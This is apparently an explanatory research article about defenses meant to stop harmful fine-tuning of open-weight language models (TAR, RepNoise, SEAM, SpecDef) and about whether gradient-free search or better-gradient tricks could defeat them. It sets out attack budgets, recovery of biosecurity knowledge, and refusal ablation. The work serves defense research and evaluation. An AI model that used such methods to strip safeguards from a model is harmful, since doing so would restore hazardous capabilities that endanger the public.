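# Gradient-free search over model weights against defenses that obstruct fine-tuning

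## Open-weight safeguards and the attacker's choice of optimizer

A large language model's behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set these weights by training, and anyone who has a copy can train the model further. This further training, called fine-tuning, is mostly used for ordinary purposes, such as adapting a model to a new language, but it can also undo protections that the developer added before release. In recent years researchers have proposed a range of defenses meant to make harmful fine-tuning fail. Many of them interfere with gradients, the quantities that standard training uses to adjust the weights. Gradient-free search instead tries altered copies of the weights and compares how well they score. An attacker may be able to use it to bypass defenses that work only by making gradients misleading. Against defenses that don't depend on this,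 it may offer no advantage and require much more computation.

### What a release gives away

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. The training data and code usually stay private. A company can open a closed model later, but it cannot reverse the release.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users of an open-weight model can switch off any filter outside the model, and that nobody can monitor what they do with their copies. The developer also can't withdraw the model. OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o after outside testers found in April 2025 that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million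 downloads a month.

A lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights. A safeguard is a change made before release so that the model refuses harmful requests or lacks a harmful capability. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, took the second approach and cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Tampering means changing a released model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) to undo a safeguard. Casper and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough data and training can undo any safeguard, so a defender can only hope to make the work onerous. A model's size helps the defender a little. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial compute and expertise, which concentrates the risk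 among well-resourced actors. Moonshot puts its model in the three-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

### The defender moves once

The defender acts before release and cannot respond afterwards. The attacker then examines the released weights and chooses the data, the objective, the optimizer (the rule that turns measurements of error into weight changes) and the number of updates. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) set out this threat model in *A Few Steps Further* and complain that most published evaluations instead test a defense against one fixed fine-tuning run, with the loss, optimizer and data budget all prescribed. Developers test even less, and Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

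Zloczower and colleagues vary how long the attacker trains and hold the attacker's other choices fixed. Researchers have also varied the optimizer, but mostly among gradient-based methods. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested their defense, TAR, against up to 26 attacks using several optimizers, but every attack was a supervised fine-tuning run. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, included optimizers that adapt to the shape of the loss when they tested their own defense, SpecDef, but these also rely on gradients.

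### Loss, gradient and curvature

Training works by reducing the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a set of example responses. In harmful fine-tuning, the examples pair harmful requests with compliant answers, so a falling loss means the model fits those answers more closely.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, illustrate part of their argument with a model that has a single weight and a quadratic loss. Two weights are enough to show everything needed here. Take

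$$L(a,b)=\tfrac12(a-1)^2+\tfrac12(b-1)^2 .$$

At $a=b=0$ the loss is 1. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight. Here it is $(-1,-1)$, so raising either weight lowers the loss. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a learning rate, which sets the step size, and subtracts the result from the weights. At a learning rate of 0.5, the first step leads to $(0.5,\,0.5)$ and a loss of 0.25. Each further step cuts the loss to a quarter of its previous value, and after four steps it is below 0.005.

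Now store the second weight in different units. Let the model hold a number $c$ and multiply it by ten before use, so that $b=10c$ and

$$L(a,c)=\tfrac12(a-1)^2+\tfrac12(10c-1)^2 .$$

At $a=c=0$ the model computes exactly what it did before, and the loss is still 1, but the gradient is now $(-1,-10)$. A step at the old learning rate moves $c$ to 5 and raises the loss to about 1,200.

The problem comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Its eigenvalues measure the curvature, and they are 1 and 1 in the first version and 1 and 100 in the second. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent is stable only when the learning rate is below two divided by the largest eigenvalue, which is 0.02 in the second version. The usual safe choice is half of that, 0.01. At that rate, $c$ reaches its target in one step, but $a$ closes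 only one percent of its remaining gap per step, so getting the loss down to 0.005 takes 230 steps instead of four.

The rewriting is a function-preserving reparameterization: it changes the weights in a way that leaves every output the same but alters training. High curvature in one direction has slowed learning in another, and the model's behavior at release would not reveal this. Rosati and colleagues build SpecDef on the same principle. The effect also appears in real models. When Rosati, Carbo and colleagues rescaled some of the attention weights of a 6.9-billion-parameter model without changing its outputs, the median number of updates it needed to reach 60 percent training accuracy on biosecurity questions rose from 125 to 225.

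### Two ways of learning which way is down

A computer finds the loss by running the examples through the model from input to output, which is called a forward pass. Backpropagation adds a backward pass, which starts at the loss and applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, using intermediate results stored during the forward pass. This produces the whole gradient, billions of slopes at once. First-order methods, such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, depend on this gradient.

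Zeroth-order methods use only values of the loss, or of some other score, obtained from forward passes. In the toy model, the loss is 0.9990005 at $a=0.001$ and 1.0010005 at $a=-0.001$. The difference, divided by the distance of 0.002, is $-1$, the correct slope. This took two forward passes for one of the toy model's two slopes, and a language model has billions of slopes. Practical methods therefore change all the weights at once in random directions and use the resulting scores to choose new weights. These methods include MeZO, a finite-difference method for fine-tuning language models, as well as evolution strategies and plain random perturbation of the weights.

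Despite its drawbacks, gradient-free search saves memory because the attacker doesn't have to store intermediate results for a backward pass. The attacker can also optimize a score that isn't smooth, such as the share of test questions answered correctly. Because the search doesn't use gradients, it doesn't matter whether they point in a useful direction.

### What counts as a successful attack

Zeroth-order search, like any other attack, succeeds if it brings back the harmful behavior, keeps the model's general ability and costs far less than training a new model.

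For Zloczower and colleagues, an attacker meets the goal only if the model stays fluent and useful while producing harmful text. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) allow the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, to fall by at most 10 percent relative to the untampered model, so a model that scored 40 percent before the attack must score at least 36 percent afterwards. They found that without such a limit, an attack can produce a model that rates as harmful on the safety measure but is too degraded to be of much practical help. A method that randomly perturbs billions of weights could easily produce such a model.

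Tamirisa and colleagues assume that nobody will use a significant fraction of the original training compute on an attack, because an attacker with that much compute could train an unprotected model instead. Their standard attack runs for 500 steps. The SpecDef paper likewise excludes attackers who have the resources to train a model from scratch or to distill the protected one, meaning to train a new model on its outputs.

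Steps are a poor currency across families of optimizers, however. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues define the recovery time of a released model with weights $\theta$ under an attack protocol $\mathcal{A}$ as

$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A})=\inf\{t:\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}[L(\theta_t)]\le\epsilon\},$$

the first update $t$ at which the expected loss on the attack data is at or below a threshold $\epsilon$. The protocol fixes the optimizer, the step-size rule, the trainable weights and any random sampling. A guarantee against a whole family of attacks has to hold for the fastest member, so adding zeroth-order methods to the family can weaken the guarantee but never strengthen it. Yet $\tau$ counts updates. One update may take a single forward and backward pass under one protocol and hundreds of forward passes under another. A fair comparison has to count passes and memory as well.

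### The measures

WMDP-bio accuracy, one of three kinds of score that recur in this literature, is a proxy for hazardous biological knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is close to dangerous material without containing it. Guessing gives a score of 25 percent, and Tamirisa and colleagues measured 70.5 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with no defense. A safeguard is meant to keep the score near 25 percent, and an attack is meant to raise it again. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. They do not infer from a high score that a model could enable misuse, since it may know the facts but be unable to put them together.

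Each paper's threshold for "recovered" is worth checking. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues count the steps until a model exceeds 60 percent on WMDP-bio. If the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, doubles first, they score that as a win for the defender. The unprotected Llama-3.1-8B starts at 48.2 percent in their measurements, so an attack that passes their threshold has done more than restore what the safeguard removed.

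BeaverTails harmfulness measures refusal. *BeaverTails* (2023) is a collection of 333,963 annotated question-and-answer pairs covering 14 categories of harm. In *Self-Destructive Language Models* (2025), which introduced the defense SEAM, Wang, Zhu and Wang pose held-out questions from BeaverTails and pass the answers to a classifier trained on the same collection. The score is the classifier's average output for the label "harmful", a procedure they take from *Representation Noising* (2024). Zloczower and colleagues also draw their questions from BeaverTails, but their scores are on a different scale because they use another judge, StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is for the harmful request.

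Researchers measure general ability with ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. Hossain and colleagues use MMLU-Pro. Wang and colleagues use four older tests (MMLU, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy), and Zloczower and colleagues average the same four over 600 questions, a sample too small for a drop of a point or two to mean much.

### Two questions about any defense

A gradient-obstructing defense is a safeguard meant to make gradient-based fine-tuning toward harmful behavior fail. The toy model can fail in two quite different ways, and the relevance of zeroth-order search depends on the type of failure.

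Suppose first that the model rounds $c$ to the nearest tenth before multiplying it by ten. The loss becomes a staircase in $c$ with flat steps, so backpropagation returns a slope of zero and gradient descent never moves $c$. Changing $c$ from 0 to 0.1 still cuts the loss from 1 to 0.5, however, and two forward passes are enough to discover this. This is an example of gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because its gradients are useless to an attacker, although harmful solutions remain within reach. The first question about a defense is therefore whether it spoils only the computed gradient or changes the loss itself.

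The version with $b=10c$ and no rounding is a case of reshaping. Its gradient is accurate, and the loss itself is steep. Moving the second weight from 0 to 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.625 in the original units but raises it to 8.5 in the new ones, and a forward pass measures that rise as accurately as a backward pass does. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues describe transformations like SpecDef as preserving "zeroth-order behaviour", meaning that the outputs and the loss stay the same at the released weights. The loss can be very different a short distance away, so a zeroth-order attacker can still notice the change.

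The second question is whether a method that uses only loss values fares any better than gradient descent when a defense does reshape the loss. It might, if taking larger steps, averaging over many random perturbations or comparing many candidates at once gets it past obstacles that stop gradient descent. But the same curvature might also hinder it, and it might need far more forward passes.

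## How defenses make gradient-based fine-tuning fail

Published defenses change the shape of the loss around the released weights but, as far as the literature shows, leave the computed gradient accurate. Depending on the defense, the loss may be nearly flat, it may be too steep for any workable learning rate, or reducing it may ruin the model before the model becomes usefully harmful.

### Training against simulated attacks

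In the oldest design, the defender simulates the attack during training by fine-tuning a temporary copy of the model on harmful data, measuring how well that worked, and changing the original weights so that it works less well next time. Henderson and colleagues introduced this design in 2023 with MLAC, a method for small BERT-style language models. According to Wang and colleagues, MLAC aimed to find weights that people could still fine-tune for benign tasks but that sat in a local optimum for harmful ones, where no small step lowers the harmful loss. Its training objective is the negative of the attacker's loss.

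Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, applied the same idea to image classifiers and image generators. They minimize

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D_A,\ \phi\sim\Phi}\,\mathcal L\big(\phi(f_\theta(x))\big)+\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D_S}\,\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x)\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $\phi$ is a fine-tuning procedure drawn from a set $\Phi$, $\mathcal D_A$ is data from the restricted task and $\mathcal D_S$ is data from the original task. The first term rewards a high loss on the restricted task after fine-tuning, and the second preserves performance on the original task. Because $\phi$ has no closed form, SOPHON alternates between loops that simulate fine-tuning and loops of normal training. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, makes this unstable because it grows without limit as the model gets worse. Deng and colleagues replaced it with losses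 whose gradients shrink as the suppression succeeds, one of which measures how far the predictions are from a uniform guess. Across seven restricted tasks and six architectures, they report that fine-tuning a protected model took at least about as much work as training from scratch.

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, brought the rehearsal to a modern chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tamirisa and colleagues begin with an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to resist tampering, and then minimize

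$$\lambda_{\rm TR}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal L_{\rm TR}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\rm retain}\,\mathcal L_{\rm retain}(\theta).$$

Each round of training samples several attacks, runs each for 64 fine-tuning steps, and computes the tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal L_{\rm TR}$ at the weights each attack produces. The retain loss combines the ordinary next-word loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's internal activations on that text.

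The defender then needs to know how a small change in the released weights would affect the loss after the attack. Suppose the attack is one gradient step, $\theta'=\theta-\eta\nabla\mathcal L_h(\theta)$, where $\mathcal L_h$ is the harmful loss. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal L_{\rm TR}(\theta')=(I-\eta H_h)\,\nabla\mathcal L_{\rm TR}(\theta'),$$

where $H_h$ is the Hessian of the harmful loss. An attack of 64 steps produces 64 such factors, each with billions of rows. TAR uses a shortcut, the straight-through estimator, which replaces all of them with the identity. In other words, it takes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it unchanged to the original ones. One consequence is that TAR never directly optimizes the curvature of the harmful loss.

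The choice of $\mathcal L_{\rm TR}$ mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximized the attacker's cross-entropy, much as MLAC does, the model learned to make that loss explode over the first few steps of the attack, but the loss stayed low at later steps. For hazardous knowledge, they switched to maximizing entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its predictions evenly over all possible next words. With this objective, the simulated attacker eventually failed throughout the 64-step run.

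In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, TAR kept restricted knowledge from being recovered but gave only weak protection to refusal. On average, the biosecurity attacks raised the TAR model's WMDP-bio accuracy only from 28.1 to 35.2 percent, compared with a rise from 31.2 to 64.9 percent for RMU, an earlier unlearning method. After attacks on TAR models in chemical security and cybersecurity, accuracy averaged 27.1 and 28.6 percent, respectively, close to guessing. TAR also lowered scores for general knowledge unrelated to the restricted subject by an average of 10.6 points. After five attacks on refusal, the TAR model complied with an average of 63.9 percent of jailbreak prompts, against 72.5 percent for the ordinary model, and TAR lowered a conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Resistance was also uneven against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added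 weights, and against some learning rates that the attacks simulated during training hadn't covered.

### Replacing harmful representations with noise

Fine-tuning can bring back harmful behavior quickly because the layers inside a safety-trained model still encode what a harmful answer would require. RepNoise, the method of *Representation Noising*, targets those internal representations. In the notation of Zloczower and colleagues, its objective is

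$$\mathcal L_{\rm align}(\theta)-\beta\,\mathcal L_h(\theta)+\alpha\,R_{\rm purge}(\theta;\mathcal D_h).$$

The alignment loss $\mathcal L_{\rm align}$ preserves refusals and general ability. The middle term raises the loss on harmful answers. The last term uses maximum mean discrepancy to measure the distance between the distribution of the model's activations on harmful text and Gaussian noise, and training shrinks that distance. If the activations look like noise, gradient-based fine-tuning on harmful data has little structure to build on.

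Wang and colleagues computed the gradients of one attention matrix on 100 harmful and 100 benign batches of text and plotted them in two dimensions. In the RepNoise model, the harmful gradients were scattered at random, but their sum over many batches still resembled the sum of the benign gradients. They use this to explain why larger datasets and higher learning rates defeat RepNoise.

Rosati and colleagues, whose first author also led the work on RepNoise, report results that fit this account. At the lowest learning rate they tried, the RepNoise model's answers were still only 9.8 percent harmful after 2,597 steps. At a rate thirty times higher, the model passed their 60 percent threshold in about 63 steps. In the runs that RepNoise resisted, the gradient shrank and the loss stayed flat. So the harmful solution was still nearby, but small steps took a very long time to reach it.

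### Making harmful progress ruin the model

SEAM doesn't hide the harmful gradient. It makes following it expensive. Wang and colleagues write $g_a$ for the gradient on harmful question-and-answer pairs and $g_b$ for the gradient on benign ones, and train the model on three terms:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\rm ul}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\rm up}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\rm sd},\qquad \mathcal L_{\rm sd}=\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}.$$

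The self-destructive term $\mathcal L_{\rm sd}$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Training lowers it, which pushes the gradients toward opposite directions. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on harmful data changes the benign loss by about $-\eta\,g_a\cdot g_b$. When the cosine is negative, this change is positive, so every step that helps the attacker also damages the model's ordinary abilities.

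The two-weight model shows the effect if its loss, $\tfrac12(a-1)^2+\tfrac12(b-1)^2$, is used as the attacker's loss and $\tfrac12(a+1)^2+\tfrac12(b+1)^2$ as the benign loss. At $a=b=0$, both losses are 1, and their gradients, $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$, point in opposite directions (a cosine of $-1$). One gradient step on the attacker's loss, with a learning rate of 0.5, cuts that loss to 0.25 and raises the benign loss to 2.25.

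The unlearning term $\mathcal L_{\rm ul}$ is the negated harmful loss. It moves the starting point further from harmful behavior, so the attacker has to take more of these damaging steps. Wang and colleagues apply a logarithm to this term to keep it from destroying the model during training. The utility-preservation term $\mathcal L_{\rm up}$ is the ordinary loss on harmful questions paired with refusals written by GPT-4o.

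Minimizing the cosine takes some work, because the derivative of a function of gradients involves second derivatives. With $\bar g$ for a gradient scaled to length one and $c$ for the cosine, the derivative is

$$\nabla\mathcal L_{\rm sd}=\frac{H_a(\bar g_b-c\,\bar g_a)}{\|g_a\|}+\frac{H_b(\bar g_a-c\,\bar g_b)}{\|g_b\|}.$$

For a model with seven billion weights, each of the Hessians $H_a$ and $H_b$ would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. But the formula only needs each Hessian multiplied by one vector, and this product describes how the gradient changes along that vector. Two gradients computed a short distance $\epsilon$ apart are enough to estimate it:

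$$H_a v\approx\frac{g_a(\theta+\epsilon v)-g_a(\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

Putting this estimate and its counterpart for $H_b$ into the derivative gives the Hessian-free version that SEAM uses, which needs four gradient computations per update for this term. Wang and colleagues prove that the error is at most $\tfrac12\epsilon\,(\rho_a/\|g_a\|+\rho_b/\|g_b\|)$, plus terms of order $\epsilon^2$, where $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ bound how fast the two Hessians change nearby. A smaller $\epsilon$ therefore helps until rounding errors dominate. In their tests, $10^{-3}$ worked well, while $10^{-6}$ and values of $10^{-2}$ or more either harmed the model before release or weakened the trap.

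The main experiment attacked Llama-2-7B with and without SEAM at several learning rates, 20 times each. Before any attack, the SEAM model scored about 51 percent on four general tests.

| Attacker's learning rate, relative to the weakest attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: general ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
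| 2.5 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 5 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 10 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Against SEAM, the weak attack fails to bring back harmful answers, and the strong ones leave the model producing disconnected words. When Wang and colleagues removed the cosine term, attacks no longer damaged general ability, so that term seems to cause the collapse. Benign fine-tuning still works. On a sentiment task, for example, the SEAM model reached 94.4 percent, compared with 94.0 percent for the original.

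Some of Wang and colleagues' other results are less favorable to SEAM. They count a model as compromised if harmfulness exceeds 10 percent while general ability stays above 30 percent. On Llama-2-7B, one long run at a low learning rate ended just short of that threshold, with 9.9 percent harmfulness and 39.2 percent ability. One weak attack crossed it, ending at 11.7 and 49.7, in a test where SEAM had trained on seven of the 14 BeaverTails categories and the attacker used the other seven. Two runs on other models also crossed it. A Llama-3 model with three billion weights ended at 17.5 percent harmfulness and 40.4 percent ability, and one with eight billion ended at 12.6 and 35.5.

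They also tried attacks designed with SEAM in mind. Adding random noise to the attacker's gradients made little difference, and they conclude that the defense responds to general pressure toward the harmful objective, even when the attacker doesn't follow the exact gradient. SEAM may therefore also obstruct optimizers that follow only a rough estimate of the gradient. However, editing the weights directly to remove an internal direction linked to refusal, without any fine-tuning, succeeded on 98 percent of harmful prompts with SEAM and 99 percent without it. Further training on more varied refusals lowered the success rate with SEAM to 36 percent.

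### Inflating curvature

With SpecDef (Spectral Deformation), the defender rewrites a few weight matrices once before release, without any training. This takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights.

Any weight matrix can be split into three factors, $W=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ rotate vectors and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ stretches them. The stretching factors are the singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest of them by a number $\alpha$, which turns $\Sigma$ into $\tilde\Sigma$, and inserts an extra linear layer $K$ that undoes the stretching:

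$$\tilde W=U\tilde\Sigma V^\top,\qquad K=U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top,\qquad K\tilde W=U\Sigma V^\top=W.$$

Apart from rounding errors, SpecDef doesn't change what the model computes, but it makes the model harder to train. For example, suppose a layer multiplies its input by 3 and $\alpha$ is 1,000. After SpecDef, the layer multiplies by $w=3{,}000$ and the compensating layer by $k=0.001$, so the combined factor is still 3. But changing $k$ by 0.0001 now changes the combined factor by 0.3. With an input of 1 and a loss of $\tfrac12(kw-t)^2$ for some target $t$, the second derivative of the loss with respect to $k$ is $w^2$, which is nine million instead of the nine it would be without the scaling. Gradient descent on $k$ is stable only at learning rates below $2/w^2$, so the highest usable learning rate drops from about 0.2 to about $2\times10^{-7}$.

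For deep networks, Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the largest singular value of the Hessian. They show that the Hessian contains blocks of the form $ABC$, where $B$ is a weight matrix and $A$ and $C$ collect everything around it. The largest singular value of the Hessian $H$ can't be smaller than that of any block inside it. Writing $\sigma_1$ for a matrix's largest singular value, they obtain

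$$\sigma_1(H)\ \ge\ \sigma_1(B)\cdot s_A\,s_C\cdot\cos\varphi_A\,\cos\varphi_C .$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_C$ are singular values of $A$ and $C$, chosen to make the right-hand side as large as possible. The cosines measure how well the main directions of the three matrices line up. If the cosines aren't close to zero, enlarging $\sigma_1(B)$ must enlarge the curvature in proportion. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the bound is weak. SpecDef therefore scales many singular values in several layers, so that some of the directions are more likely to line up. In small test networks, raising one matrix's largest singular value from 10 to 5,000 raised the Hessian's from about 10 to about 4,000.

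High curvature forces the attacker to take more steps. For Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, the best possible first-order method on convex losses, the number of steps needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows with the square root of the curvature. For plain gradient descent on general smooth losses, the bound grows with the square of the curvature. Rosati and colleagues also found that many language models stop learning at rates below about $10^{-6}$, because the updates become too small to have any effect. Once SpecDef pushes the highest stable rate below that level, the attacker has no usable learning rate. Adam's rescaling of each weight's update doesn't solve this problem. In the example above, Adam can keep the step in $k$ from growing with the gradient, but even a tiny step in $k$ has a huge effect on the output.

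The main test of SpecDef used Llama-3.1-8B after another method, ELM, had removed its biosecurity knowledge. SpecDef scaled the top 25 singular values in five randomly chosen layers. Each run then fine-tuned the model on biosecurity questions with AdamW, a version of Adam, with three runs at each of five learning rates spanning a factor of 30. Without SpecDef, the model passed 60 percent accuracy in 26 to 120 steps on average. With a multiplier of 10,000, perplexity doubled in every run, usually within about ten steps, and accuracy ended at 19 to 22 percent, worse than random guessing.

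Stopping harmful fine-tuning on BeaverTails took a larger multiplier. At 10,000, all three runs collapsed at the highest learning rate, but at every other learning rate at least one run passed the harmfulness threshold before collapsing. Making every run collapse took a multiplier of one million. On gpt-oss-20b, where fine-tuning trained a small set of added weights, a multiplier of 10,000 was enough but 1,000 was not.

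Rosati and colleagues tested three optimizers that adapt to curvature against SpecDef on the biosecurity task. Sophia collapsed in every run at a multiplier of 1,000, AdaHessian at 10,000, and Muon at 100,000. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate only the Hessian's diagonal, which describes the curvature of each weight on its own. On a problem small enough for the researchers to compute the full Hessian, SpecDef had put most of the curvature off the diagonal, in interactions between weights. Even Newton's method, which uses the exact Hessian, works less well when the Hessian changes quickly, and SpecDef often causes such changes.

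The outputs barely change at release, even at extreme multipliers. The table gives the change in each score after SpecDef; lower perplexity is better.

| Multiplier | WMDP | Perplexity | MMLU | Winogrande | ARC | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.1 | −0.01 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| 100,000 | −0.1 | −0.01 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.0 | −0.02 | +0.1 | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 |

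These tests cover only the model as released, though. SpecDef blocks fine-tuning for every purpose, including the harmless uses that make open weights attractive, whereas SEAM leaves those largely intact. A small multiplier can also backfire, because the extra sensitivity sometimes speeds up Adam's learning without making it diverge. An attacker who knows about the rewriting can also undo it by adding layers, and Rosati and colleagues calculate how many this takes.

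### Fifteen defenses in two strategies

Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defenses, twelve of them from 2025 or later, into two groups. Twelve of the fifteen use anchoring, which is meant to keep the harmful loss high during fine-tuning. The other three (SEAM, SDD and CTRAP) use self-destruction, which lets the harmful loss fall but is meant to reduce the model's general ability in the process. They classify MLAC as anchoring, even though its paper is called *Self-Destructing Models*. SpecDef and SOPHON are not among the fifteen.

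A separate grouping concerns how each defense represents the future attacker in its training loss. Zloczower and colleagues find four templates:

| Template | What the defender trains for | Defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Robust-alignment basin | Refusals and ability survive any bounded change to the weights or activations | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Harmful-information removal | Activations on harmful text carry no useful structure | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
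| Look-ahead | The model behaves as intended after a short simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
| Coupling trap | Progress on harmful data damages benign performance | SEAM, SDD |

KT-IPA combines two templates. LoX reaches the same kind of basin without further training, by extending the weight change that safety training produced. AntiDote is a borderline case. It trains against weight patches that an adversary network generates, and Zloczower and colleagues treat it as look-ahead in their discussion.

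The look-ahead template is $\mathcal L_{\rm align}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta')$, where $\theta'$ are the weights after the simulated attack and $R$ penalizes the behavior the defender wants to prevent at those weights. It can be used for both anchoring and self-destruction. Booster uses it for anchoring, by penalizing the drop in harmful loss after one simulated step. CTRAP uses it for self-destruction. It also simulates one step, but trains the resulting model to print a fixed error token on ordinary dialogue. SDD gets a similar effect from data alone. It teaches the model to answer harmful questions with fluent but irrelevant text, so that unlearning this habit should also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

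In every template, the defender prepares for an attacker with some limit, such as a bounded change or a short training run, and nothing enforces the protection beyond that limit. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that the protection should wear off with further training, and this mostly happened in their re-tests.

### Most defenses don't make gradients explode

SpecDef works by making gradients explode, but not all defenses do. Rosati and colleagues measured the singular values of the weight matrices in models protected by earlier methods, including TAR and RepNoise. The values closely matched those of the unprotected model, and none exceeded about 15, so these methods had not raised curvature by enlarging the weights. Their gradients were often larger than normal at the start of fine-tuning, but in the runs where RepNoise and two unlearning methods resisted fine-tuning, the gradients then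 became very small.

Rosati and colleagues suggest that the harmful loss is flat in these models because the activations line up with directions that the weight matrices stretch very little. If so, a mild increase in curvature should help the attacker. They tested this at a learning rate where the defenses had held. With the added curvature, the RepNoise model, which had stalled at 46 percent accuracy after 510 steps, passed 60 percent in about 26 steps. The TAR results were less consistent: average accuracy rose from 30 to 51 percent, but at least one run collapsed. The evidence for the flatness explanation is therefore good for RepNoise and weaker for TAR. Zloczower and colleagues also warn that TAR's refusal objective doesn't necessarily flatten the harmful loss.

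### Four kinds of obstruction

A defense affects an optimizer only through the loss surface, whatever method the defender used to shape it. Obstructions fall into four kinds according to their effect on that surface.

Fine-tuning can fail because of **a wrong backward pass**, in which backpropagation returns something other than the true slope of the loss, as it did when the toy model rounded one of its weights. The fifteen defenses, SOPHON and SpecDef don't cause this, and no other published weight-level defense appears to, because the attacker runs backpropagation on their own computer and changing the weights doesn't break the chain rule. The closest case is Deep Ignorance, a model whose developers filtered hazardous text out of its training data. At one learning rate, Rosati and colleagues could retrain it only after averaging each gradient over more examples, and they suggest that its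 gradients may be obfuscated. But a noisy gradient that becomes useful with averaging is still right on average.

On a **plateau**, the gradient is correct but tiny. For example, suppose a model has a single weight $a$ and loss $1/(1+e^{20(a-1)})$. At $a=0$ the loss is almost exactly 1 and the slope is about $-4\times10^{-8}$, so gradient descent hardly moves, even though the loss at $a=2$ is close to zero. RepNoise is the best-supported example of a defense that creates a plateau. TAR, MLAC, SOPHON and the other anchoring defenses probably create plateaus too, but for most of them nobody has shown that the loss is flat.

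A defense can give the loss **extreme curvature**, as SpecDef clearly does. The gradient is correct and large, but it changes so quickly that any step big enough to change the model meaningfully overshoots.

**The descent direction ruins the model.** The gradient is correct, but following it makes the model's general ability collapse. SEAM, SDD and CTRAP are designed to cause this. SEAM's unlearning term and refusal training also make weak attacks stall, so it may combine this collapse with something like a plateau. Its cosine term only constrains the directions of the gradients on harmful and benign data, and the resulting guarantee covers small steps. A model that is both harmful and capable could still exist further away, in a direction that neither gradient points to.

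## Gradient-free attacks on defenses against adversarial examples

Researchers studying image classifiers encountered useless gradients several years before anyone tried to protect open-weight language models. Some of them overcame the problem with attacks that needed only the classifier's outputs. This history is the main reason to think that gradient-free search could defeat safeguards in a model's weights, but attackers broke most of the image defenses by finding better gradients.

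An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would hardly notice the change. The attacker starts from an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ and looks for a nearby image $x'$ on which the classifier's loss is high:

$$\max_{x'}\ L(f(x'),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

The limit $\epsilon$ caps the change to any pixel value, often at 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated steps that raise the loss and reduces any pixel change that exceeds $\epsilon$ back to the limit. Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, so a low figure means the attack worked.

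### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

A defense that masks gradients makes PGD fail without removing the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows directly from a defense's design. They distinguish three kinds and give a way around each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defense includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. An attacker can get around this by running the defense normally on the forward pass and replacing it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It also works on the toy model that rounds $c$ before multiplying it by ten. If the attacker ignores the rounding on the backward pass, the slope at $c=0$ changes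 from zero to $-10$, and one step at a learning rate of 0.01 moves $c$ to its target of 0.1.

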